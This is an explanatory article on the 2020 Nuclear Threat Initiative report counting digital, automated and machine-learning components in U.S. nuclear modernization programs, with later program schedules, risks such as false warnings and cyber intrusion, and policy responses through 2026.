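# The 2020 Nuclear Threat Initiative Report on Digital Technology in U.S. Nuclear Weapons

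## What did the report examine, and what did it count?

In November 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a U.S. nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, published *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, by Erin D. Dumbacher and Page O. Stoutland. The report examines how much digital technology is going into the new U.S. nuclear arsenal and what could go wrong with it. Dumbacher and Stoutland wrote it for military and civilian leaders in the Departments of Defense and Energy, and for the people in Congress and the executive branch who oversee them.

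Dumbacher was then a senior program officer for scientific and technical affairs at NTI, and Stoutland was the vice president in charge of that work. Dumbacher had served on the cyber and national security team of the Office of Management and Budget. Stoutland, a chemist, had spent ten years at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a center of U.S. warhead design. Two members of NTI's technical advisory group, Jill Hruby and James Gosler, were special consultants. The Smith Richardson Foundation funded the project.

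### The arsenal and its age

The United States can deliver nuclear weapons by land-based missile, submarine and bomber, which together make up the triad. The submarines are the most likely to survive a first strike. The land-based missiles can launch within minutes but are the most exposed to such a strike. Bombers are visible, so a president can move them as a signal to allies and adversaries. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, connects the triad to the president. It includes the satellites and ground sensors that warn of an attack, the airborne command posts, and the links that carry orders to the forces.

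All of this equipment has to meet what specialists call the always/never requirement: nuclear weapons must always work when properly ordered and must never be used otherwise. These two goals conflict. An extra lock, for example, guards against misuse, but it can also jam when the order is real.

The United States had renewed its nuclear forces twice before, in the 1960s and the 1980s, and in 2020 it still relied on much of what it had bought then. The 14 Ohio-class submarines entered service between 1984 and 1997, the first Minuteman III missiles in 1970, and the B-52H bomber in the 1960s. The Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, says in its current summary that most of the triad is near or past its planned end of life. Ashton Carter, the secretary of defense in 2016, argued that the choice was between "replacing them or losing them". The Obama and Trump administrations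 both backed a broad replacement program, though experts still disputed its cost and whether every part was necessary.

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System shows how old the equipment had become. The military first fielded it in 1963, and it carries Emergency Action Messages, which order commanders in the field to act. In 2016 GAO reported that the system ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer from the 1970s. It also stored data on floppy disks from the same era until solid-state storage replaced them in late 2019. The arsenal was already partly digital, though people often describe it as pre-digital. Floppy disks are a digital medium, and Dumbacher and Stoutland acknowledge that nuclear systems have long had some digital and semi-autonomous parts. They describe a move from old, fairly isolated computing to newer computing with many more connections.

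### How the authors counted

NTI examined how far digital, automated or autonomous technology would enter nuclear weapons and the systems around them. Nobody outside the government can inspect those systems, so Dumbacher and Stoutland relied on documents. They counted programs, meaning Air Force, Navy, Space Force or Energy Department initiatives, which they identified mainly from the budget requests for fiscal years 2020 and 2021. Those requests describe in general terms what the money is for. For each program, the authors noted any plans for digital or automated parts and any explicit rules on cybersecurity or autonomy. They also recorded its stage of development, using budget codes for Defense Department programs and the equivalent life-cycle phases for warheads.

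The report also drew on other public material, including studies by Congress's research agencies, requests for proposals and statements by contractors. In the spring and summer of 2020, NTI held 17 in-depth interviews, by phone or video, with specialists in defense, cybersecurity and nuclear technology, and told each of them that the project would use only unclassified information. The report's figures cover the weapons, their delivery vehicles and NC3, but not upgrades to the weapons laboratories or the digitization of manufacturing.

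For the second half of its count, the report defines process automation as software that performs "if, then, else" functions and so relieves operators of repetitive or urgent tasks. It defines machine learning as software that finds statistical relationships in past data and works from those. Machine learning software is harder to predict in a new situation because it doesn't follow rules that a person has written out, as process automation does. The report used a looser standard for "digital," counting any program that involved at least some new digital components or upgrades.

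The results by service were these.

| Service | Programs | With new or upgraded digital components | With automation or machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 25 | 23 | 4 |
| Space Force | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Navy | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Energy Department | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 41 (89%) | 11 (24%) |

Only five programs, two in the Air Force and three in the Energy Department, had no new digital parts. The Navy ran about a sixth of the programs but nearly half of the automated ones. The report found no plan to let a machine decide whether to launch, and no sign that the government was considering it.

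Nearly half of the 46 programs would be able to serve both nuclear and conventional missions, as the B-52 and B-21 bombers do, though the report gives no exact figure. For at least four programs, public documents described no program-specific cybersecurity rules, and the programs relied on department-wide resources instead. These programs may have a gap in protection, or the services may have rules that they don't publish.

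The report also sorted 38 Defense Department programs by budget phase, on a scale from 1 (basic research) to 7 (operational system development). None was in the first three phases. Eight were in phase 4, where engineers build and test prototypes of components, and nine were in phase 5, system development and demonstration. The remaining 21 were in the last two phases, and on this basis the report concludes that most of the programs were in or near operational development. But two of those 21 were in phase 6, which is a budget category for management support rather than a stage of development. That leaves 19 programs in phase 7, exactly half of the total. Still, because no program was at the research stage, engineers had already made many of the design choices, and this is largely why the report treats the issue as urgent.

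### What the numbers can bear

The 89% figure is the share of programs that include at least one new digital component. It does not mean that nine-tenths of the arsenal is about to become digital. A bomber that gets new cockpit displays counts the same as a missile system designed around modern software. The report also does not weight programs by cost or importance, so an entire new land-based missile force and a package of upgrades to an aircraft already in service each count once.

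Dumbacher and Stoutland also did not count how many of the systems now in service contain digital parts, though the floppy disks show that some do. Without that baseline, the 89% figure cannot show how much more digital the arsenal is becoming. Almost any large military purchase in 2020 probably included a new digital component, and they expected replacements for old equipment to be digital.

A more serious weakness is that the count is least complete for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where digital technology most directly affects warning and launch orders. According to a note under the report's table, many command and control systems do not appear in the data as separate programs. Elsewhere, the report cites an estimate that more than 150 existing NC3 systems need modernization or integration with new equipment, over three times the number of programs in the whole sample.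 Renewing NC3 is also expensive, at about $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul*, an account of an April 2026 Senate hearing. Energy Department documents were scarcer as well, so the department's count of zero for automation is weak evidence that the weapons laboratories planned none.

The 24% figure needs even more careful reading because it puts process automation and machine learning in one column, although the authors treat their risks as quite different. An automatic switch for backup power at a missile base is counted together with software that searches satellite data for signs of an attack. The authors do not say how many programs belong to each category, so readers cannot tell from the table how much machine learning the Pentagon planned for its nuclear forces. They also describe the share inconsistently,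 as "nearly one-quarter", "just over 20 percent" and "roughly one-fifth". Eleven out of 46 is 23.9%, so "nearly one-quarter" fits best.

Budget requests describe plans, which may not be carried out. The authors note, for example, that the government requested an automated set of "Courses of Action" in an early notice for the military's nuclear planning network but never awarded the contracts. The public record is also incomplete. The authors could not establish which digital upgrades the Navy planned for its new Columbia-class submarine, so they described those of the Virginia class, an attack submarine that will share software with the Columbia class.

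The count is hard to check from outside because the published report never lists the 46 programs, so a reader cannot see why the authors included one and left out another. The table has 39 Defense Department programs (25, 6 and 8), while the text and the chart of budget phases have 38. The text describes 38 programs as "still in research and development", so perhaps one had already left that stage, but the authors do not explain the difference. For the share of programs with both nuclear and conventional uses, an endnote cites a table in the appendix, but the appendix has no table. It describes the method and offers the full data set on request.

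The count is still good evidence that most nuclear programs visible in the public budget included a new digital part. That is enough to justify asking whether security work was keeping up, which is how the report uses it. The count cannot measure how much the finished arsenal will depend on software. The report is fairly open about this, calling the data a snapshot and warning that the gaps may affect the results.

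### The schedule in 2020 and in late 2026

The 2020 report projected that the largest new systems would arrive within about a decade. It also said that the submarine, the land-based missile, the bomber and a new cruise missile would all have passed Milestone B by the end of 2020. Milestone B is the Pentagon's decision to let a program enter engineering and manufacturing development.

The B-21 has kept closest to the plan. Dumbacher and Stoutland expected at least 100 bombers, with the first entering service in the late 2020s. In April 2026 General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's most critical weapons programs, told senators that the first aircraft was on track to reach Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027. By June the program had begun combined developmental and operational testing, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operational Pilot Flies B-21 as Top General Pushes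 Urgency*. In November the service announced that a test aircraft had made the B-21's first weapon release, using a conventional weapon. It still aims to declare the bomber operational in 2027, though Trevithick (2026), in *B-21 Raider Has Released Its First Weapon*, calls that schedule tight.

The report gave 2031 as the year the first of at least 12 Columbia-class submarines would enter service. The shipyard is due to deliver the lead boat to the Navy before then, but the target for delivery has moved from 2027 to 2028. Even the 2028 date was in doubt for part of 2026. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, the Navy's director of submarine programs, said that at the pace of work in February, March and April, the remaining hours of work would have taken about four years, as Gossrow (2026) reported in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery*. The shipyard has since raised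 its weekly output to nearly two and a half times the early-2026 rate. If it can hold that pace, delivery in 2028 is feasible again, and the submarine may still enter service in 2031.

The land-based missile's schedule has slipped the most. The 2020 report listed it as the Ground Based Strategic Deterrent, due to begin replacing Minuteman III in 2028. The Air Force now calls it Sentinel and plans for a first operational capability in the early 2030s. Its estimated cost rose from $78 billion to more than $141 billion, The Cipher Brief reports, and work stopped in 2024 for a review that federal law requires when a weapon's cost climbs too far. During the review, the Pentagon revoked the program's Milestone B approval, according to *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026). In February 2026, GAO identified software as one of the continuing causes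 of delay, according to *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026). On December 5, 2026, an official said a new approval was near, according to *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026). The Air Force had stacked an inert missile upright in September and plans the first flight for 2027.

So Sentinel, one of the four systems that Dumbacher and Stoutland expected to clear Milestone B by the end of 2020, was waiting to clear it again six years later. GAO warns that the Air Force may have to operate Minuteman III through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. The delay leaves more time to settle Sentinel's design, including its software. It also prolongs the period that Dumbacher and Stoutland described in 2020, when new command and communications systems have to work reliably with both the old missiles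 and their replacements.

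## Why might digital parts make nuclear weapons less dependable?

Dumbacher and Stoutland list several ways digital equipment could fail its operators. An intruder might tamper with a system. Jamming or a flood of traffic might cut operators off during a crisis. Sensors or databases might supply false information, by accident or because an adversary planted it. Software might also behave in unexplainable ways even without an attack, and new tools may work poorly with older equipment.

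Each of these makes it harder to be confident that the always/never requirement holds. A proper launch order may not arrive if a communications link goes down, and leaders who receive false data may respond to an attack that isn't happening. Deterrence also depends on confidence, because it works only if an adversary expects retaliation. The NTI report argues that if U.S. leaders or their adversaries come to doubt the weapons, deterrence will weaken and relations between nuclear powers may become less stable. Erica Borghard also warns, in an Atlantic Council analysis, that reliance on digital technology gives adversaries more weaknesses to exploit.

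The link to deterrence is the least certain part of this argument. Deterrence depends on what people believe about the weapons, and a hidden flaw can't change those beliefs until someone finds it. An adversary who found one would still have to count on disabling enough submarines, missiles and bombers at once to escape retaliation. The argument is stronger for accidents and false warnings, which can do harm whatever anyone believes about the arsenal.

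### Five uses of automation

The report describes five uses of automation and machine learning and plots them on a chart. One axis runs from process automation to machine learning, and the other shows the potential risk from cyberattack or unreliable AI. The chart has no numbers, and the authors present it as an illustration of their judgment. In the text, they rank only three of the uses, with backup power at the low end and cyber defense and early warning higher up.

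The backup power project replaces a switch at the Minuteman III missile bases. The old units had begun to flip between main and standby power when they shouldn't, which wore them out faster. The new one measures the incoming power and switches automatically. A failure could strain equipment at the site but, according to the report, would not affect the launch controls. The automated switch probably makes the force more dependable, since the old units were already malfunctioning.

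Maintenance software predicts which parts will soon fail. The Navy used sensor data to order parts in advance for its F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters, which cut repair time by 45% and the number of parts ordered per repair by 40%. The Super Hornet is not part of the nuclear triad, so these results only suggest what the method might do for nuclear forces. A bad prediction would usually mean a wasted part or a grounded aircraft.

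The report includes a very different Navy project under the same heading. It uses machine learning to analyze underwater sound and could help locate an adversary's missile submarines in a crisis. This software might be more dangerous if it works than if it fails. Herbert Lin, who studies security and emerging technology at Stanford University, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that a country able to find its rival's submarines may be more likely to attempt a disarming first strike.

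In cyber defense, software searches networks for intruders and for weaknesses to patch. The Navy's budget request for 2021 included NC3 in this work and proposed machine learning to speed up the response to attacks. Such a tool could miss an intrusion and leave the attacker inside the network. It could also mistake normal traffic for an attack and block it, which could be just as serious on a network that carries launch orders.

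Nuclear planning software has a more direct influence on what a president might order. U.S. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, designs attack plans on the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN). One part lets commanders at different headquarters build plans together. Another, the Mission Planning and Analysis System, processes data on the effects of different weapons and produces targeting recommendations. One of NTI's interviewees placed this tool "right in the decision-making process", though people appear to remain in control. A flawed estimate could still leave a president choosing among bad options with little time to question them.

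In 2020 the Air Force planned to upgrade this planning software until fiscal year 2024 and then decide whether to deploy it fully. Its decision is not publicly clear as of 2026. Lin wrote in 2025 that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control.

The stakes are highest in early warning. The Next Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR) satellites will watch for the heat of missile launches, and a ground system called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) will process their data. In 2020 the plan was for FORGE to take in data from many kinds of sensors and use machine learning to pass on warnings faster, which supporters said would give a president more time to decide. If the system missed a launch, the president would lose that time. The authors also warn that a false alarm could be catastrophic if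 nobody could understand why it occurred.

FORGE is now partly in service. The Space Force delivered FORGE's first key component in 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2025). Space Systems Command, the service's purchasing arm, has since announced that operators accepted new data-processing software. The command said the software would make warning faster and more accurate but did not mention machine learning, so it is unclear how much of the 2020 plan is in use.

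The part of FORGE that will control the satellites is further behind. In May 2025, officials expected to finish it in 2028 and planned to run the first new satellite on an interim system, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025). GAO had warned in 2020 that the ground system might not be ready in time. The Space Force had also dropped its funding for a mobile version, and its plans for a ground system that could survive an attack were still conceptual.

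The satellites are also late. The goal in 2020 was to launch by 2025, but the Space Force later delayed the first launch to geosynchronous orbit until March 2026 at the earliest, according to *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (Breaking Defense, 2025). *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the service retired the last two satellites of a constellation begun in 1970, while it was still preparing to field the next generation. For now, missile warning depends mainly on the generation in between, the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS).

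### No "dead hand", but machine learning close to the decision

Specialists call a system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision a "dead hand". Dumbacher and Stoutland had only public evidence that the United States had no plan to build one. That evidence cannot rule out a secret program, but it is consistent with what officials were saying. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was enthusiastic about military AI, but in 2019 he said of nuclear command and control that "there is one area where I pause".

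Dumbacher and Stoutland take this to mean that AI will not enter the NC3 architecture at all, which goes further than what Shanahan said. They also note that the budget requests included machine learning for NC3 systems, such as the Navy's network defenses and the processing of warning data. Shanahan's statement is compatible with those requests if he meant the launch decision and the requests concerned the systems around it.

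Those surrounding systems could still shape the decision even if dead hands were banned. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader would still make the choice, but would have only the machine's output to base it on. People also tend to defer too readily to computers, which researchers call automation bias.

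### Where machine learning goes wrong

Dumbacher and Stoutland call machine learning "fragile" because a small change in the data can lead the software to misclassify something, and software that works well in one environment may be unreliable in another. An adversary can also design inputs to fool the software. Its developers often can't tell which features of the data it relies on, so they may be unable to explain a particular result.

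These problems don't affect all machine learning equally. The report defines the term broadly enough to include linear regression, which fits a straight line to data and is easy for anyone with the numbers to check. Neural networks that recognize images are far harder to inspect. Someone who reads "machine learning" in a budget request therefore can't tell from the term alone how opaque the software will be.

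More capable systems have not removed these weaknesses. In 2025 Lin still described the inner workings of advanced machine learning as generally incomprehensible to people. Lin argues that such a system can detect that certain data usually accompany an attack but cannot identify what caused them. It also depends on the quality of its data, and its users can recognize a bad answer only if they have known facts to check it against. This is a severe limit for missile warning, because nobody has data from a real large-scale nuclear attack. Developers have to rely on tests, exercises and simulations, and a real attack might look different. Deceptive inputs probably remain a danger too, since an adversary can keep looking for new ones as the software improves.

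### Why a good detector can still be wrong

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in every million events that might deserve an alert is a real attack, and that a detector catches 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm for 0.01% of other events. In a million events, it will almost certainly catch the one real attack, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore about 1%.

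If a second detector is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first one's, both would give a false alarm together only once in 100 million events. Most of that benefit disappears if the two share a fault.

| What sounds the alarm | False alarms per million events | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 100 | about 1% |
| Two detectors with independent errors | 0.01 | about 99% |
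| Two detectors that share 1 in 100 of their false alarms | about 1 | about 50% |
| Two detectors that share all their false alarms | 100 | about 1% |

If the two detectors miss attacks independently, requiring both to agree doubles the share of real attacks missed, from 0.1% to about 0.2%. Reducing false alarms this way therefore means missing more attacks, an example of the always/never conflict. The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If a crisis raised that likelihood to one in 10,000, an alarm from a single detector would be correct about half the time.

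In November 1979, a training tape ended up in an operational U.S. warning computer and set off a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified it as a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that an attack would produce. Two such programs given the same tape would have shared the fault and produced the same wrong answer, so someone had to look beyond the data to see the mistake.

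The same concern applies to software reused from one generation of satellites to the next. According to GAO's 2020 assessment, officials generally planned to reuse SBIRS software for Next-Gen OPIR. Keeping code that has been in service for years makes sense because engineers know how it behaves. But the old and new satellites might then make the same mistake, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence that both are right.

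### Security as an afterthought

Most of the report's evidence on procurement concerns weapons in general. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2018 that the Pentagon's weapons had become more networked and more dependent on software, which gave attackers more ways in. Operational tests of systems that program officials believed were secure uncovered vulnerabilities that could have disrupted missions. GAO concluded that the Pentagon was "just beginning to grapple with the scale" of the problem. In June 2020, it still found inconsistent software practices.

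These findings show that a program office's own confidence is poor evidence of security, though they don't show that any particular nuclear system was insecure. This matters for an argument that rests on confidence. Similarly, the Navy had no uniform or effective way to measure the threat, according to its 2019 cybersecurity review.

Dumbacher and Stoutland attribute much of this to incentives. Managers had to meet cost and schedule targets, and many had more training in hardware than in software. They may also have been reluctant to ask for help. A RAND study of the Air Force's nuclear programs described a fear of being "laughed out of the room".

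One result was what an interviewee called a "whack-a-mole" approach, in which engineers patch each weakness as they find it. Patching is necessary, but it cannot rule out undiscovered weaknesses or tampering with a component before it arrived. Late fixes also add cost and delay.

The services were starting to respond by 2020. The Air Force asked for nearly $70 million for fiscal year 2021 to make its weapons more resistant to cyberattack, about 80% more than the year before. Michael Abbott, the technical director of a Space Force cyber squadron, says in the Space Systems Command announcement that FORGE's developers treated security as fundamental "from day one". Dumbacher and Stoutland wanted this kind of practice, but the claim comes from the service that is building the system.

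A part can also fail without any attacker. The B61-12, a modernized nuclear bomb, used a commercial capacitor that cost about $5. The capacitor passed every system test, but officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that builds the warheads, doubted it would still work reliably in 20 to 30 years. The problem delayed the bomb by almost two years and raised its cost by as much as $700 million. The W88 warhead had the same problem.

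This was a supply-chain failure, and it is weak evidence about digital technology in particular, because analog electronics use capacitors too. It does show that one cheap part can delay two weapons at once. It also shows that quality control worked, since officials caught the flaw before it made a weapon unreliable.

The B61-12's digital equipment has been less troublesome. Testers found one component with a cyber vulnerability and thought they could fix it cheaply. Aircraft with a digital connection to the bomb can use its guided tail, but the bomb also has a fallback, since aircraft with only an analog connection can drop it unguided.

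### When nuclear and conventional forces share systems

Digital systems are easy to connect, which can lead nuclear and conventional forces to share them. This sharing, called entanglement, creates a danger even when everything works. If an adversary attacked a shared satellite or command center to gain an advantage in a conventional war, the United States might think a nuclear strike was coming. Dumbacher and Stoutland note that U.S., Chinese and Russian command systems all serve both kinds of forces, so any of the three countries could make this mistake.

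The 2020 Nuclear Threat Initiative report expresses particular concern about Joint All Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon plan to connect information from all the services. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the plan and NC3 were "intertwined" because NC3 would operate in parts of the new system. FORGE raises the same issue, since it will process data from sensors that the military built for more than detecting nuclear launches.

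Separating all nuclear systems from conventional ones would be expensive and could make some systems easier to destroy. For example, if the military also placed its warning equipment on commercial satellites, an adversary would have to hit more targets to disable U.S. warning systems. But Strategic Command has warned that it would be hard to certify commercial systems as fail-proof. Digital tools are also not the only cause of entanglement, since governments sometimes combine nuclear and conventional roles on purpose to save money or keep an adversary uncertain.

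### The case that AI can lower the risk

Dumbacher and Stoutland also see benefits in digital technology. Better analysis of warning data could prevent false alarms, and faster analysis could give leaders more time. Machine learning could help defend networks against attacks that move too quickly for people to follow. Keeping the old systems isn't a safe alternative, because they have their own faults.

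Lin adds some uses of AI that get less attention. It could help decide who may go near nuclear weapons by flagging signs of trouble among the people who handle them, for a human to investigate. It could also check the identity of people entering, for example by how they walk. Both uses would strengthen human control. In warning systems, AI could resolve conflicting signals faster, though Lin accepts that it might also produce more false ones.

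Lin considers AI less risky when mistakes do little harm, when people have time to review its output and when they can check the output against known facts. It also helps if industry already uses something similar, if the rest of the system can run without the AI and if an independent safeguard limits the damage from a failure. By these standards, predictive maintenance is a good candidate for AI. Planning tools are safer in peacetime, when experts can study a target list for weeks, than in a crisis. In early warning, mistakes could do great harm and people have little time to review the output, so the case for AI there depends heavily on independent checks.

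This is more useful to officials than the 2020 chart, but it still doesn't produce a score. Lin thinks the criteria are too different to combine into one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes that the Pentagon and the Energy Department's nuclear agency develop a standard assessment method and apply it alongside their other modernization decisions.

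The Pentagon does not seem to be rushing to put AI into its nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote in June that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat", although work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continued. The department was concentrating on using AI for intelligence, planning, operations and office work, and had used it to support recent operations in Iran.

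Conventional uses like these can also carry nuclear risk because of entanglement. Lin gives the example of an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, the country that lost them might see the attack as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, even though no nuclear system used AI.

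## What did the report recommend, and what has the government done since?

Dumbacher and Stoutland recommended giving digital security and reliability the same priority as cost, schedule and performance. They also called for tests designed for digital systems and a nuclear policy that accounts for the new technology. The government has since acted in all three areas, mostly through audits, general rules and statements of principle. The Council on Foreign Relations, where Dumbacher now works, says in its profile *Erin D. Dumbacher* that the report led Congress to require a fail-safe review, which examines safeguards against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. The report's link to the other measures is much less clear.

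### Security alongside cost and schedule

Under the first recommendation, a digital system would have to meet minimum thresholds for security and reliability before it joined the nuclear forces. The administration and Congress would agree on the thresholds, which would cover at least five kinds of risk:

- intrusion, including attacks that exploit weaknesses in the system
- loss of access in peacetime or a crisis, for example through jamming
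- corrupted information, including false signals and poisoned data
- automated or machine learning software whose logic people cannot explain
- engineering or management problems that arise when new tools join older systems

Under the report's recommendations, two Pentagon undersecretaries, one for research and one for procurement, would check a system's security and reliability at every procurement milestone. Independent testers would confirm the results before the system entered service, and testing would continue afterward.

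Dumbacher and Stoutland argue that managers with cost and schedule targets will put off security unless they have to meet a security target too. They accept that the change would take money or time. If an old system is worn out and its replacement can't wait, they would spend more. In other cases they would relax the schedule or the performance requirements. They do not estimate the total cost.

The report also sets no numerical threshold. Engineers can express reliability as a failure rate, but security is harder to measure because an attacker needs only one weakness that the testers missed. Explainability has no agreed unit. Still, without a fixed standard, officials under pressure can decide that the systems they have are secure enough.

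Even a fixed standard is useful only if someone is willing to delay a program that doesn't meet it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) already requires critical technologies to reach a certain maturity before development starts, but GAO found that most of those in the three programs with available data had not reached it. Responsibility for enforcement is also divided. Strategic Command coordinates the modernization of NC3, but the services buy most of the equipment and NNSA manages the warheads. People NTI interviewed in 2020 described oversight by the Office of the Secretary of Defense as limited.

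Audits since 2020 suggest security work has continued to lag. In 2022 GAO found that NNSA had fully adopted only four of six basic cybersecurity practices in its ordinary computer systems, including those used for weapons design. NNSA also had no strategy for managing cyber risk in nuclear weapons IT, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*. GAO says in its current summary that NNSA's work on cyber risks to specific weapons and manufacturing equipment is still in its early stages. NNSA also hasn't completed a program to guard against insiders that it began in 2014.

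Less is on the public record about command systems. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general opened an audit of how the department was handling cyber risks to high-risk NC3 systems (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity*, 2026). The announcement contains no findings, and opening an audit is not evidence of a fault. Detailed results of cyber tests on nuclear systems, including those from the Pentagon's test office, are generally secret, so outsiders can more easily see whether agencies follow good practices than whether a particular weapon would withstand an attack.

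Officials could apply the recommendation to Sentinel, the new land-based missile. The restructured program needs a new Milestone B approval, the kind of checkpoint where Dumbacher and Stoutland wanted officials to assess security. But the program is under heavy schedule pressure. GAO calls Sentinel "software-intensive", and program officials worry that the main contractor won't finish the software in time, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Sentinel software development “slower than anticipated,” GAO says* (2026). It is unclear whether the new approval will depend on any security threshold.

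The government was paying some attention to cybersecurity before the NTI report. Earlier in 2020, the bipartisan Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed steps to protect nuclear command and control. Senators put some of the commission's proposals into a defense bill that summer, months before Dumbacher and Stoutland published the report. Later audits and rules match the report's first recommendation, but they could have resulted from that earlier work.

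### Testing beyond the requirements

The second recommendation is an extra layer of testing designed for digital systems that will join the nuclear forces. Dumbacher and Stoutland considered the Pentagon's existing test rules insufficient. If a system could not pass, they wanted officials to seriously consider another approach.

Ordinary testing checks a system against a list of requirements. This works fairly well for process automation, such as the backup power switch at the Minuteman III bases, because testers can try values on either side of each limit in the switch's rules. Machine learning software has no such limits to check, so it can pass every test and then fail in a case nobody thought of.

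JASON, a group of scientists that advises the U.S. government, recommended that the Pentagon go beyond the stated requirements and "probe outside the boundary of expected behavior" for weaknesses. It drew this lesson from private industry, where developers have found it very hard to foresee every error.

Warning software might be required to recognize a known type of missile within a few seconds of launch. Testers could show that it meets this requirement by playing it recordings of such launches. Following JASON's advice, they would also test it with sunlight glinting off clouds, a fire at a fuel depot, a partly broken sensor and a decoy built to fool it. They would be looking for conditions that make the software unreliable, so that operators know when to distrust it.

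Running more ordinary tests cannot replace this kind of probing. If software has a true error rate of *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it makes none, testers can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Three thousand error-free tests therefore support a claim of less than one error in a thousand, but a claim of less than one in a million requires about three million. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble those in real use, and an adversary who chooses the inputs can make sure that they don't.

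Probing requires skilled testers, realistic data and time. It has no natural end point, because the next unusual case might cause a failure.

Several general rules now apply to military AI. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires a review process and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 added security requirements for the AI systems the Pentagon buys and a framework for assessing AI models, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

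None of these rules is specific to NC3. The directive covers weapons, so it probably does not apply to software that sorts warning data or suggests plans. Some lawmakers seem to see the same gap. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Pentagon may have stricter, secret rules for nuclear systems.

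The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 comes closer to what JASON advised. It would write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that covered systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The department would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. But the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A much smaller office would probably struggle to take on more demanding tests.

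A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), sets more detailed requirements for what it calls high-consequence uses of AI. Before the military could deploy such a system, it would have to complete realistic tests, with simulated attacks where feasible, and document how the system could fail. It would also need procedures for operators to override the software and for the mission to continue without it. An official at or above the level of undersecretary or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve the system in writing. Congress would normally get at least 15 days' notice.

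These requirements are close to the tailored controls that Dumbacher and Stoutland wanted, but the bill is ambiguous about early warning. Its definition of high-consequence AI mentions any use related to NC3. The uses it requires the defense secretary to put in that category include nuclear targeting and launch, but not missile warning.

Both texts are still proposals. The House passed its version of the 2027 defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, 2026. A motion to move the Senate version toward debate had failed on July 14, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft.

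### Warnings, alert levels and land-based missiles

The third recommendation is that nuclear policy should change as the technology does. Dumbacher and Stoutland want officials to understand how a more digital arsenal affects their options, though they don't think technology should determine policy. On this recommendation, they mostly offer questions. The new forces could stay in service until the 2080s, and nobody can predict with much confidence how software or cyberattacks will have developed by then.

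Dumbacher and Stoutland ask at what stage a person should verify a warning if machine learning analyzes the sensor data. An analyst who checks the raw data can catch something the software misread, but this takes skill and some of the few minutes available. An officer who sees only the finished alert can act faster but has little basis for disagreeing with it. They do not recommend either option. They also ask how officials should present the extra information to leaders in a crisis, and whether rival governments need new ways to reassure each other.

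Cyber and AI risks also raise the question of whether to change the forces' alert posture, or how quickly they are ready to launch. Some of NTI's interviewees suggested ending "hair-trigger" alert. Forces that take longer to launch would give officials more time to discover that a warning was false. But they might also be easier to destroy in a surprise attack, and a rush to put them back on alert could make a crisis worse.

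The interviewees disagreed more sharply about land-based missiles, which some would eliminate. The NTI report does not give their reasons, but an obvious one is the risk of a false warning. A president who believes an attack is coming may feel pressure to launch these exposed missiles before they are destroyed. Without them, a president could wait, because the submarines would probably survive.

Other interviewees saw the missiles as a hedge against threats to command and control, arguing that they may be less sensitive to cyber risks than submarines or bombers. The report doesn't explain this view either. One possible reason is that the missiles sit at fixed sites with wired connections, while submarines and bombers depend more on radio links.

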